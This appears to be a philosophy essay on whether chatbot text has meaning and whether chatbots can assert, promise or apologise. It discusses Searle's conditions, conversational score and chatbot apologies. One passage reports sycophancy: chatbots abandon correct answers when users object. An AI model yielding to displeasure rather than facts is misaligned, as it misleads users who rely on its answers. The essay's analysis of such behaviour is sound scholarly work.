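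The assistant's voice is more stable than the views it expresses. A system prompt can give the assistant another name and manner, but this need not matter much. A museum attendant whose cheerfulness is an act still tells visitors when the museum closes. A leading question can also change the assistant's opinion, which is more serious. If the attendant's stated closing time depended on what the visitor seemed to want, the attendant would not be a consistent source of information, even if their character stayed the same.

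Role play alone does not show that the assistant's sentences are hollow in Austin's sense. An actor's promise on stage is hollow because everyone understands that nobody should rely on it. Museums, however, deploy chatbots for visitors to rely on, and visitors do rely on them. In this respect, the assistant's role is closer to a job than to a part in a play, though the developer and the museum define the job.

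### Training on the concept of assertion

A developer can also train a model on the difference between asserting something and just producing the words. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a long document that describes how they should think and behave. The honesty norms in the January 2026 version apply to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, but not to performative ones, which both sides understand are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. Under these norms, Claude does not lie when it brainstorms, writes a persuasive essay or plays a role that the user has set up. But Anthropic wants it to avoid even the white lies that many people allow themselves.

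Under these norms, Claude should treat the same sentence differently in different settings. "The museum closes at six today" should be true in an answer to a visitor but can be false in a short story. Training on these norms could make the assistant's factual statements more reliable and discourage flattery, but it would not establish that Claude has first-person views that its sincere assertions express. The constitution assumes that Claude can make sincere assertions, but a model could learn to follow the norms, or only to describe them, without having any views.

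In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models draw a similar line when judging other people's words. They used sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Both halves can be true at once, but asserting them together is absurd because someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment.

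The researchers gave 12 models sentences based on 200 propositions and asked whether what a speaker called Robin said made sense. The models generally accepted absurd sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading aloud, acceptance of the absurd sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 points for those that did not. For ordinary sentences, it rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively. Rewording the absurd sentences did not make the models accept them more often, so the models were not just responding to familiar wording.

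The models did less well at connecting the sentence to Robin's state of mind. In one scenario, her evidence shows that something is true, but she believes it is false. When asked what she could say, the models chose only the denial. But when asked who might say the Moorean sentence, they included a speaker in her position. Models in one family, and Claude Haiku 5.5, mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The models were judging Robin's words, so the experiment does not test whether they apply the requirement to their own outputs. But it gives a reason not to infer that a model is following the rules of assertion just because it understands them well.

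### Sensitivity to correction

Post-training can make a chatbot respond to correction, as well as giving it a function and a default voice. Williams and Bayne observe that chatbots often defend their outputs, give reasons for them and withdraw them if someone shows that they are unsupported, much as people do with their assertions. A base model might do the same when continuing a conversation between reasonable people, but it could just as well continue a quarrel in which nobody concedes.

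A model can respond to the user without responding to the facts. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes constraints that a model inherits from those that still operate when it answers. A text-trained model inherits the results of checks that people made before they wrote the text. If a closing time changes after training ends, the change cannot reach the model's answers through that text, but it can through a live source, such as a timetable that the software fetches. Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". Further measurements can expose an error if the sentence comes from a calibrated instrument, but if a language model produces it because such numbers fit the genre, nothing in the process that produced it would expose the error.

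Reynolds predicts that feedback from human preferences will make chatbots better at conversation before it makes them more responsive to facts, and that access to records will help mainly where a missing record was the problem. The findings on sycophancy fit the first prediction. A chatbot that gives up a correct answer because a user objects is sensitive to correction, but it is responding to the user's displeasure rather than to the facts.

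A museum could test whether its chatbot's answers depend on the museum's hours or on what visitors expect. If the chatbot prints "six" when asked for the closing time, a visitor could reply, "Are you sure? I thought it was five." A good informant would keep to its answer, perhaps after looking the time up again, but would change it if the museum changed its timetable. Post-training can push a chatbot towards this behaviour. However, an electronic sign that runs off the timetable would pass the same test without intending anyone to believe anything.

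## Whether the words have meaning without a speaker's intention

If the electronic sign in a museum's entrance shows the wrong closing time, the words on it are clearly English and clearly false. Someone at the museum chose those words and meant something by them. No person chooses the words of a chatbot's reply, so if the chatbot has no communicative intentions either, it is not obvious why "The museum closes at six today" should mean anything when it appears on a visitor's screen.

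Stone and Stojnić present the problem as three claims, any two of which rule out the remaining one:

1. Chatbot text is meaningful.
2. Text is meaningful only if whatever produces it has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Cappelen and Dever, whose Whole Hog thesis credits ChatGPT with intentions, reject claim 3. Bender and her colleagues reject claim 1, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue against it in detail in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also holds that the outputs are literally meaningless, but adds that users make believe they mean something. Stone and Stojnić reject claim 2 because they think words do not get their meaning from intentions even when people speak. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise proposes to judge chatbots by theories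 of what gives language, rather than thought, its content.

Rejecting claim 1 has the awkward consequence that a chatbot's sentence cannot be false, because a meaningless string cannot be false. If the museum in fact closes at five, the visitor will want to call the chatbot's sentence false, but a sceptic has to say instead that it tends to give English speakers a false belief. Stone and Stojnić point out that complaints about flattery and invented quotations also assume that chatbot text means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the consequence. They say that if a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bat", there is no fact about whether the word refers to animals or to sports equipment. Readers assume that it refers to animals because the answer is useful only if it does.

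### Why words seemed to need intentions

Grice used intentions to explain what speakers mean. Later philosophers also used them to explain what words refer to and which words a person has uttered. For example, English has two words spelled "racket". One means a piece of sports equipment and goes back through French to Arabic, and the other means a loud noise and began as an imitation of one. According to the philosopher David Kaplan, a person who says "racket" utters whichever word they intend to repeat, and the sound and spelling are only clues to that intention.

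Saul Kripke gave intentions a similar role in passing on names. People today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects them to him. Kripke thought that everyone who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same individual as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain.

Words such as "that" and "she" seem to depend on intentions even more, because their standing meaning leaves open what they refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will picture Maya in the glasses. But if Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, it is easy to read "she" as Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can settle which woman "she" refers to, and that nothing settles it if a chatbot produces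 the sentence. They say the same about "tall". A five-year-old who measures 130 cm is tall for his age but short for a human being, and the speaker decides which comparison is relevant.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and the same ones could belong to endlessly many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. A speaker therefore has to intend to use one set of conventions, though they think this intention can be implicit and need not take conscious effort. If Sita has a thought about the flying animal and this leads her to say "bat", she has implicitly intended to refer to the animal. They argue that a language model has no such thoughts, only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

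### Causal chains and conventions

Mallory distinguishes this objection from two others. Externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history, can object that a chatbot has no suitable connection to the things its words seem to be about. The other objection is that speech is meaningful only if the speaker follows conventions, and that following a convention requires being able to do otherwise. Driving on the left, for example, is a convention because people could drive on the right instead.

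Externalism is at least as useful to those who think a model's words can refer. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe someone who first hears of Peano from an unreliable website, which says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The proof was actually Gödel's. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, so she has referred to him even though her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model could refer to Peano in the same way, because the text it learned from has a history of meaningful use. This is also a reply to part of the octopus argument, which treats the training text as form without meaning.

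Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least implicitly intend to use the name as the website did. Steffen Koch suggests that a model's design takes the place of this intention, since developers build models to use words just as the training texts use them. Green doubts this, because some of those texts record people describing things they could see, or apologising, and it is controversial whether a model can do either. But Koch may not need such a strong claim, because a model can preserve a name's reference without doing everything with the name that people do.

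Stone and Stojnić answer the objection about conventions by comparing a chatbot to a chess program. The program does not intentionally follow the rules of chess, but people are entitled to treat its outputs as moves. In their view, a chatbot's words likewise need only fit the conventions of English.

Stefano Predelli holds the more radical view that artificially generated text contains no words at all. Mallory thinks this view makes it impossible to understand how people use chatbots. Predelli's view still needs an answer, because a string without words cannot have the meaning of an English sentence.

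### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić begin their argument against claim 2 with human mistakes. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is still about rats and is false, and the contestant loses the point even if everyone realises it was a slip. On Kaplan's view, the contestant mispronounced "cats" and said something true.

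Stojnić (2021), in *Just Words*, explains such slips with psychologists' models of speech production. A speaker first forms a message that is not yet in words. A concept in the message activates an entry in the mental lexicon, the store of words in long-term memory. The activation spreads to related entries, for example from "dog" to "cat", and the speaker selects the most active one. Later stages supply its grammatical form and sound. Someone who says "tennis bat" for "tennis racquet" has selected the wrong entry, whereas someone who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has selected the right entries but swapped two sounds.

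Stojnić concludes that the lexicon entry a person selects determines which word they utter, whatever they intended, just as someone who reaches for a racquet but picks up a bat has picked up a bat. Entries in two people's lexicons count as the same word if both trace back to the same coining through chains of speakers who learned it from each other. The aardvark's name is therefore a new word that happens to look like the emperor's.

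To apply this account to chatbots, Stone and Stojnić need models to select words in a comparable way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models can even distinguish the two kinds of bat, arguing that "bat" always gets the same vector, or list of numbers. This is true only of the starting vector. As the model processes a text, it adds information from other words to the vector, so "racket" near "tennis" ends up with a different vector from "racket" near "din". Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish fine-grained senses of words in this way.

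Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that a model's tokens often do not match whole words. But speech is not neatly divided into words either. Someone who hears "I want a racket" has to work out that the speaker did not say "I want to rack it". Tokenization is therefore not a good reason to deny that models select words.

It is less clear that Stojnić's original theory covers language models. In 2021 she denied that parrots and recording devices utter words, partly because they lack a human mental lexicon, which language models also lack. Her later account with Stone is more permissive and counts even a mindless program that stitches together retrieved passages as producing English. This seems reasonable, since a recorded museum announcement surely contains English words in some sense. But the psychological evidence about slips concerns people and does not show what could take the place of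 a human lexicon.

### Pronouns and the rules of discourse

If a speaker's intention were the only thing that could settle what "she" or "that" refers to, many chatbot sentences would have no definite meaning. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language settle it. One of their examples is "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him." If the sentence means that Liz poked someone because of the tickling, "him" refers to Phil. If it just compares two things that happened to Stanley, "him" refers to Stanley, whose name is in the same grammatical position in the first half.

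Stone and Stojnić's main evidence is an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this sentence odd because they take "her" to refer to Reagan and assume the speaker used the wrong pronoun. If they were just looking for the most plausible intention, they should settle on Thatcher, the only woman mentioned. Stone and Stojnić say the sentence still sounds odd if the speaker explains that they meant Thatcher. They conclude that, by a rule of English, the parallel between the two halves makes "her" refer to Reagan, rather than just giving a clue to what the speaker has in mind.

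An intentionalist can reply that "her" still refers to Thatcher, and that people are reacting to how clumsily the speaker conveyed the intention. Stressing "her" makes the sentence acceptable, and an intentionalist can say this is because the stress gives a better clue to the intention. Stone and Stojnić answer that the stress changes the structure, so that the halves are no longer parallel in the same way.

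The rules also give a definite answer only once something has settled the structure. In the tickling sentence, something must already determine whether the halves describe a cause and its effect or are parallel. A person's planning of the sentence could do this, but in a chatbot it would have to be something in the internal processing, which researchers would probably find harder to identify than a sense of "racket".

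The two example sentences cause less trouble. The visitor's question makes one museum prominent, and "today" refers to the day of the conversation. The "you" in "I will remind you tomorrow" can refer to whoever is reading, just as the "you" on a billboard reading "Jesus loves you" refers to motorists its makers never met. Green accepts that some outputs may have no definite reference, as when a model prints "Aristotle" and nothing indicates whether this is the philosopher or the shipping magnate Onassis. But people are sometimes ambiguous without realising it, and this does not make the rest of what they say meaningless.

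### Photocopies, ants and new names

Text can also get its meaning from other text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a biography page about Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier. The accidental copies still refer to Shakespeare because the author of the original did. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning and ask whether the new sentences that chatbots produce could have it too.

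Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false but still meaningful, because the words come from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the grammar. A second program picks single words from its data at random and might, by chance, print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would then have its meaning but the string as a whole would not, because nothing in the process binds the words together. They compare the string to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

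Good grammar is not enough either, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Lederman and Mahowald therefore look for a process that is sensitive to intelligibility, meaning whether someone could understand the string by the conventions of the language. Language models seem to qualify, because a model trained on intelligible text usually produces intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

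This also explains why a chatbot differs from waves or ants. Ants could leave tracks in the shape of "The museum closes at six today" even if nobody had ever written English, whereas a chatbot prints the sentence because people have written many others like it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns. They imagine people who speak English*, a language with the grammar of English but completely different meanings. If these people had written the same strings, training would have produced the same model with the same outputs. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whether the originals were in English or English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally have meaning. The copies would differ in meaning because the originals would. So the example shows that a model's internal workings alone do not determine what its words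 mean, which anyone who appeals to the history of words already accepts.

Green reaches a similar conclusion in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, using Austin's division of the locutionary act into smaller acts. One of these, the "phatic act", is uttering words as words of a certain language and grammar. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means that the dog barks, as long as he is sensitive to its being a noun followed by a verb. His words are true or false even though he does not understand them. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would not be words. Green argues that language models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar, and that their words therefore keep their usual meaning. Unlike arguments based on names, this one also covers words such as "not" and "every".

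A sceptic could say that Green requires too little. Austin required the speaker to utter the words "as conforming to" a grammar. Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a model represents its data as language, because developers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans. If Austin's phrase requires the speaker to recognise the words as language, sensitivity to grammatical patterns may not be enough.

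New names are a problem for the idea that chatbot text inherits all its meaning. When asked to rename a historical figure and then describe him, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference if nobody in the training text used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this would be easy to explain if GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists can say that it did, because attributing the intention to GPT-4 explains its behaviour well. They need not think that GPT-4 is conscious or intelligent.

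Stone and Stojnić reply with the example of a human player of the same game who gives much the same description but has misremembered the facts and means Paul Barras. In their view the text is still about Robespierre, so the player's intention does not fix the reference. This example is less convincing than the slip of the tongue, because one could equally say that the player has made false statements about Barras, as Lucy did about Peano. Stone and Stojnić can answer that Lucy took over an existing name, whereas only the description gives the player's new name a reference. Even if new names require intentions, "museum", "closes" and "six" are existing words, so the problem does not affect the statement about the closing time.

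### Whether slips borrow their meaning

The quiz contestant did not intend to say "rats", but did intend to speak English and answer the question. A sceptic can argue that the slip counts as English only because of these wider intentions. A chess player who means to move a knight but moves the bishop by mistake has still made a move, because the player is playing chess, whereas a cat that pushes the bishop to the same square has not. Slips therefore show that a word does not need its own intention, but not that something with no intentions at all can produce words.

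Other examples from human speech have the same limitation. Miller (2025), in *Words Without Intentions*, imagines a thief lost in the passages under a monastery. The thief sees someone approaching and knows that this person speaks one of two languages, but not which one. The same sound is a one-word question about the library in one language and about the chapel in the other, and either answer would show the thief the way out. Miller argues that when the thief makes this sound, he utters a word without intending either word in particular. But he does intend to utter a word. The sleep-talker who murmurs a promise to climb the Eiffel Tower comes closer to having no intention at all, but still had intentions when learning English.

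This defence weakens claim 2 a great deal, because the claim now requires only a general intention to use the language. People can supply that intention for a chatbot. The people who wrote the training text intended to write English, and the museum wants the chatbot to answer visitors in English. None of these people chose the sentence about the closing time, but the weakened claim does not require anyone to. A sceptic could insist that the producer itself must have the general intention, but the photocopier and the chess program count against this, since both depend on people's purposes without having their own.

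Hattiangadi and Schoubye's appeal to implicit intentions does not solve the problem either. The contestant spoke because of a thought about cats, so if that thought fixed the meaning, "rats" would have meant cats. They could instead define the implicit intention as whatever internal state selected the word, but that is very close to Stojnić's view, and a language model may have such a state too. Claim 2 therefore looks too strong, at least for familiar words, and it is reasonable to treat a chatbot's sentences as ordinary English.

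If so, "The museum closes at six today" is true when the museum closes at six and false when it does not, even if a chatbot produced it. It does not follow that the chatbot, or anyone else, has asserted it. The contestant's sentence about rats was false although the contestant never meant to say anything about them. Green makes a related point about Bender and her colleagues, who inferred that the text has no meaning because there is no communicative intent behind it. It would be just as mistaken to infer that someone is performing a speech act because the text has meaning. If no reminder arrives, "I will remind you tomorrow" is false, but this does not settle whether anyone has broken a promise.

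## What gives an utterance its force, and whether a model can promise

"I will remind you tomorrow" can be a promise or a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man buys groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match what he bought, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas a mismatch in the detective's list is a mistake in the list. A promise is like the shopper's list, and a forecast is like the detective's. If no reminder comes, a speaker who was forecasting was mistaken, but one who promised has failed to do something.

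A person who makes a promise usually uses a familiar form of words, intends to take on an obligation, and has a hearer who starts to rely on them. Philosophers disagree about which of these gives the utterance its force. The disagreement seldom affects whether a person's utterance counts as a promise, but it matters for a chatbot, which can produce the words and lead a hearer to rely on them even if it has no intentions.

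### Conventions and intentions

Austin traced force to convention. He held that a speech act needs an accepted procedure in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances, with a conventional effect. He distinguished two ways an attempt can go wrong. It misfires if the act is not performed at all, as when a passer-by declares a ship named or the other person does not accept a bet. Someone who promises to come to lunch without meaning to come has still promised, but Austin called this an abuse of the procedure. A critic who calls a chatbot's promises empty could therefore mean that it makes no promises or that it makes insincere ones.

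Strawson accepted Austin's view for some acts. Legal procedure makes it a verdict when the foreman of a jury says "guilty" at the right moment, whereas a spectator who shouts "Out!" at a cricket match does not dismiss the batter. Strawson also thought that convention governs some less formal acts, such as introducing someone with "This is Mr. Smith". But he thought that an objection, like the warning about thin ice, need not depend on any convention of this kind. If a speaker in a debate says something that counts against the previous speaker's claim, the remark is an objection largely because of how the speaker takes it to bear on that claim. Austin once wrote that speech acts are conventional in the sense that a formula such as "I warn you" could make them explicit. Strawson replied that this shows only that they are capable of being conventional.

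When a convention fixes an utterance's force, the speaker's intention may hardly matter. Green and Michel cite triple talaq, a Sunni Muslim practice in which a husband divorces his wife by saying "talaq" three times in front of her, whatever he intends. They accept that people can appoint almost anything to perform conventional acts like this, because the appointee needs no particular mental abilities. But they deny that warning and asserting work this way, so triple talaq does not show that a chatbot can warn or assert.

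Ruth Millikan's idea of convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is less demanding. A "natural convention" is a pattern that spreads by copying, because of the weight of precedent. One pattern copies another if it would have been different had the earlier one been different. A language model's phrases seem to meet this condition, since training on different text would have produced different phrases. But a photocopy of a written promise meets it too, and the photocopier has not promised anything. So copying a conventional pattern may not be enough to make a promise, even when it reproduces the usual wording.

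### Searle's rules

In *What is a Speech Act?*, Searle (1965) explains speech acts using both conventions and intentions. He distinguishes rules such as table manners, which regulate something people could do anyway, from constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. Without the rules of American football, people could carry a ball across a line but could not score a touchdown. Searle thinks speech acts depend on constitutive rules, which often have the form "X counts as Y".

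David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of promising, found it mysterious that a person could create an obligation by an act of will, and compared it to transubstantiation. Searle's answer is that asking how a promise creates an obligation is like asking how a touchdown creates six points, because in both cases one can only state the rule.

But Searle thinks that a speech act takes more than rules, because the speaker must also mean something by it, as people usually do not when they make a chess move. Intentions are not enough either. In his best-known example, Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to believe he is a German officer, so he recites the only German he knows, a line of poetry that asks whether the listener knows the land where the lemon trees bloom, and hopes they will think he is telling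 them so. Searle argues that the soldier does not mean by this line that he is a German officer, because what people can mean depends partly on what their words mean. A chatbot presents the opposite problem, because its words are right for the act but it may lack the intention.

### The conversational score

David Lewis and others model a conversation as having a score, a running record of things like who is speaking, what is under discussion and what everyone takes for granted. On this approach, the force of an utterance is the change it makes to the score. If an attendant says "The museum closes at six today" and the visitor accepts it, either of them can then say "So there's time for the café" without explaining why. Some linguists add a to-do list to the score, which grows when someone accepts an instruction. A promise could similarly add an item to the speaker's own list.

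Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, applies this idea to text that a language model may have written. People receive promises, orders and job offers by email, but they can no longer be sure that a person wrote them. If speech acts require a speaker's intention, people should stop treating such emails as promises or offers unless they know that a human wrote them. The hearer's uptake can't replace the speaker's intention, because most accounts explain uptake as recognising that intention. Cousens would rather give up the intention requirement than the practice of promising by email, and suggests that an utterance's force depends on how it changes the score.

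This fits how people already talk with chatbots. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly observes that users and chatbots ask each other for clarification, repair misunderstandings and challenge each other on details. Later turns build on earlier ones, as they do between people. Still, he sees nothing in a chatbot's design that would justify crediting it with beliefs or intentions.

The account has two difficulties, however. First, an assertion and a conjecture with the same content would add the same proposition to the score, although the person who asserts it takes on more obligations. The score would therefore also have to record what each party owes the others, but whether a chatbot can owe anyone anything is part of what the account was supposed to explain. Second, the score can change without anyone performing a speech act. If two visitors notice the electronic sign together, they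 can both take the closing time for granted, though neither has told the other. Cousens could reply that a speech act has to be a move by a participant in the conversation, but would then have to explain what makes something a participant.

### Whether conventions need participants

Intentionalists can use this question against all the conventional accounts. Austin's procedures require certain people as well as certain words. The divorce formula, for example, works only when a husband says it to his own wife. Piwek, in *Conversational large language models are speakers*, sets out a demanding definition of speaking, as a person's contribution to a "language game", a social activity whose norms the participants must care about. If speaking requires this, a chatbot that produces the right words does not perform the act, just like the spectator who shouts "Out!"

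Conventionalists can reply that institutions often decide who counts as a participant without considering anyone's mental state. Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?* that priests and officials perform many acts through their role rather than their private intentions. A distracted umpire can still give a batsman out. Likewise, a chess club could enter a program in its tournament, and the program's moves would count whether or not it cared about winning.

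Suppose the museum's café takes bookings through its chatbot, which prints "Your table is booked for one o'clock." If the café has set up the system so that this message reserves a table, the visitor has a booking regardless of what the model intended. (How a court would treat the booking is a separate question.) But it is the café that owes the visitor a table, not the chatbot. Institutional rules therefore explain more easily how a chatbot's words create an obligation than how the chatbot itself could have one.

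The table applies the accounts to five outputs, on the assumption that the sentences have their ordinary meanings and that nobody has shown that the chatbot has the intentions in question.

| Output | Austin: procedure | Strawson: convention or intention | Searle: rules and intentions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: "The museum closes at six today" | Unclear, because it is hard to name a procedure for stating | Not shown, because the chatbot must intend the visitor to believe it through recognising that intention | Not shown, because it must be an attempt to inform and convince | Yes, if the visitor accepts it and the conversation builds on it |
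| Warning: "The ice on the pond is very thin" | Unclear, for the same reason | Not shown, because the chatbot must also intend to put the visitor on guard | Not shown, because it needs a similar intention | Yes, if it changes what the visitor has to take into account |
| Chess move: "Knight to f3" | Yes, if the players accept the program as a player | Yes, because the rules of the game fix it | Yes as a move, but nobody need mean anything by it | Yes, because it changes the position |
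| Promise: "I will remind you tomorrow" | Only if the procedure is open to chatbots | Not shown, because the chatbot must intend the user to take it as a promise | Not shown, because the chatbot must intend to take on an obligation | Only if the score can record a debt of the chatbot's |
| Apology: "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong time" | Only if the procedure is open to chatbots | Not shown, because the chatbot must intend the user to take it as an apology | Not shown, because it needs a similar intention | Perhaps, if it changes what the user can still complain about |

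The chess move is the easiest case because the rules fully determine what a move does, and a move commits the player to nothing outside the game. A promise is harder because it creates an obligation that lasts after the conversation ends.

### Searle's conditions and the reminder

Searle set out nine conditions for a sincere promise. He limited them to explicit promises, such as "I promise to remind you tomorrow", but people often use "I'll remind you tomorrow" to make the same promise. Two systems might print the shorter sentence after a user mentions a dentist's appointment. One is a chatbot with no timer and no memory of past conversations. The other is an agent that enters the reminder in a scheduling tool, which sends it the next morning.

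| Searle's condition | Chatbot with no timer | Agent that schedules the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speaker and hearer know the language, are conscious of what they are doing, and are not under threat, acting or joking | Disputed, mainly because of "conscious" | Disputed for the same reason |
| 2. The speaker expresses a proposition | Yes, if the sentence's ordinary meaning is enough | Yes, on the same assumption |
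| 3. The proposition is that the speaker will do something in the future | In form, although the system cannot do it | Yes, if "I" covers the tool as well as the model |
| 4. The hearer would prefer the speaker to do it, and the speaker believes this | The user probably would, and the model may represent this | The same |
| 5. It is not obvious to both that the speaker will do it anyway | Yes | Yes, unless the user has already seen the reminder in a calendar |
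| 6. The speaker intends to do it | No sign of a plan that it could carry out | The scheduled task is some evidence of an intention |
| 7. The speaker intends the utterance to create an obligation to do it | No clear evidence | No clear evidence, since scheduling does not require this |
| 8. The speaker intends the hearer to believe that 6 and 7 hold, through recognising this intention from the conventional use of the sentence | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
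| 9. By the rules of the language, the sentence is correct and sincere exactly when 1 to 8 hold | Yes for "I promise to remind you" | The same |

Condition 4 separates promises from threats. A teacher who tells a lazy student "I promise you I will give you a failing grade" uses the word "promise" only for emphasis. Condition 5 requires a promise to have a point. Searle remarks that a happily married man who promises not to leave his wife next week is likely to worry her. Under this condition, if the agent schedules the reminder first and shows the user the calendar entry, "I will remind you tomorrow" becomes more like a report of what it has done.

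The agent does much better than the chatbot on conditions 3 and 6. A simple timer may send the reminder without running the language model again, but a friend who sets a phone to send a message automatically also keeps a promise that way. The chatbot has no timer and will not do what it said, yet it may not be making even an insincere promise. For insincere promises, Searle replaces condition 6 with the requirement that the speaker intends the utterance to make them responsible for intending to do the act. Even a swindler has this intention. If the chatbot lacks it, it has made no promise, and in Austin's terms its attempt has misfired.

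Condition 7, which Searle calls the essential one, is the hardest for both systems to meet. His example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who never intended to take on an obligation to marry a woman and so did not promise to marry her. Institutions may still go by what someone appeared to promise, as the jury in the novel does when it finds against Pickwick. Searle can say that the jury was wrong, since Pickwick had promised nothing.

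Searle also gives rules for the words "I promise", which a machine could satisfy more easily than his conditions. Under the essential rule, saying the words counts as undertaking an obligation if the speaker is talking about a future act of their own, the hearer wants it, the speaker believes the hearer wants it, and it is not obvious that the act will happen anyway. The rule includes no requirement that the speaker intend to take on the obligation, so if the agent can have the relevant belief, a conventionalist could argue that it has promised. Searle would object that the rules work only against the background of his general conditions, including condition 8, which explains what it is to say the words seriously. He admits that he is not completely confident about this. Someone might object that a speaker only has to say the sentence seriously to a hearer who knows the language.

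In later work on classifying speech acts, Searle says that the point of a promise is to undertake an obligation, and that a promise does not by definition aim at any further effect on the hearer. A model may have no aims about what the user believes, but on this account that is less of an obstacle to promising. The remaining obstacle is whether the model can undertake an obligation.

Liberman (2020) tries to explain the obligation through the mental state that a promise expresses. A person who resolves to do something is committed to doing it, other things being equal. Someone who publicly expresses such a resolution takes on the same commitment, whether or not they have made it. This explains why an insincere promise binds a swindler, who could have made the resolution but chose not to. It is not clear that the theory extends to the chatbot, because it derives the norms on promises from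 the norms on resolutions, and the chatbot may be unable to resolve to do anything.

### Reliability and obligation

Reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for an obligation. If the agent has sent its last thousand reminders on time, that is an excellent reason to rely on it, but an alarm clock can be just as reliable without having any obligations. A forgetful friend who promises a reminder is obligated to give it, even if nobody should count on getting it.

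As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can withdraw a claim, but needs the other person's permission to withdraw a promise. A person can also drop a plan without permission. Researchers could test whether saying "I will remind you tomorrow" adds anything to an agent's plan. They would give two agents the same scheduled reminder, but let only one of them say that sentence to the user. The next day, the reminder would get in the way of a more urgent task. If both agents drop the reminder equally readily, the sentence has added nothing to the plan. If the agent that said it would remind the user asks the user first, or finds another way to send the reminder, it is treating what it said as a reason to act.

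Passing the test would still not prove that the agent owes the reminder, because it might only be behaving as people who have promised behave. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A system responds to norms if it follows them and corrects itself in ways that keep the conversation working. It owns them only if it treats what it says as commitments for which others can hold it to account. Leighton thinks language models respond to norms but don't own them. The difference would be harder to detect in an agent that kept track for several weeks of what it had said it would do and explained its failures, but responding to norms, however well, may not be enough to own them.

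*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that promises, orders and assertions always create commitments and entitlements between particular parties. If a friend promises a reminder, the user has a claim on that friend. If a chatbot produces the same words but cannot owe anything, the user may feel entitled to a reminder that nobody owes. The paper argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy for the company that runs it does not close this gap. Even if a reliable agent usually delivers the reminder, the user has no clearer idea whom to blame when it fails to arrive.

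### Apologies

If the reminder fails to arrive and the user complains, the chatbot will probably produce the words of an apology. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz describe opening a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by telling it that an earlier wrong answer had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that it wanted to "help make things right", but it had to ask what the wrong answer had been about.

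Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with two kinds of human apology. At one end is the rote apology, like a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold, which matters little to anyone. At the other is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve features, including accepting responsibility for the wrong, naming the moral principle involved, committing oneself to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt. Copilot's wording suggests sympathy, but Magnus and colleagues think that no feeling lies behind it. They recognise that this does not settle whether Copilot's apology is genuine, because many genuine apologies fall short of Smith's ideal.

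Green and Michel argue that a machine's apology will be insincere as long as the machine cannot feel regret. But an insincere apology is usually still an apology, just as an insincere promise is still a promise. To show that a chatbot cannot apologise at all, one has to show that its attempts misfire.

Magnus and colleagues offer several arguments for this stronger conclusion. One is that apologising does something, whereas asserting does not, so a chatbot that could assert might still lack the standing to apologise. Austin came to think that assertions do something too, which weakens the contrast. The point about standing still holds, because people can normally apologise only for what they are responsible for.

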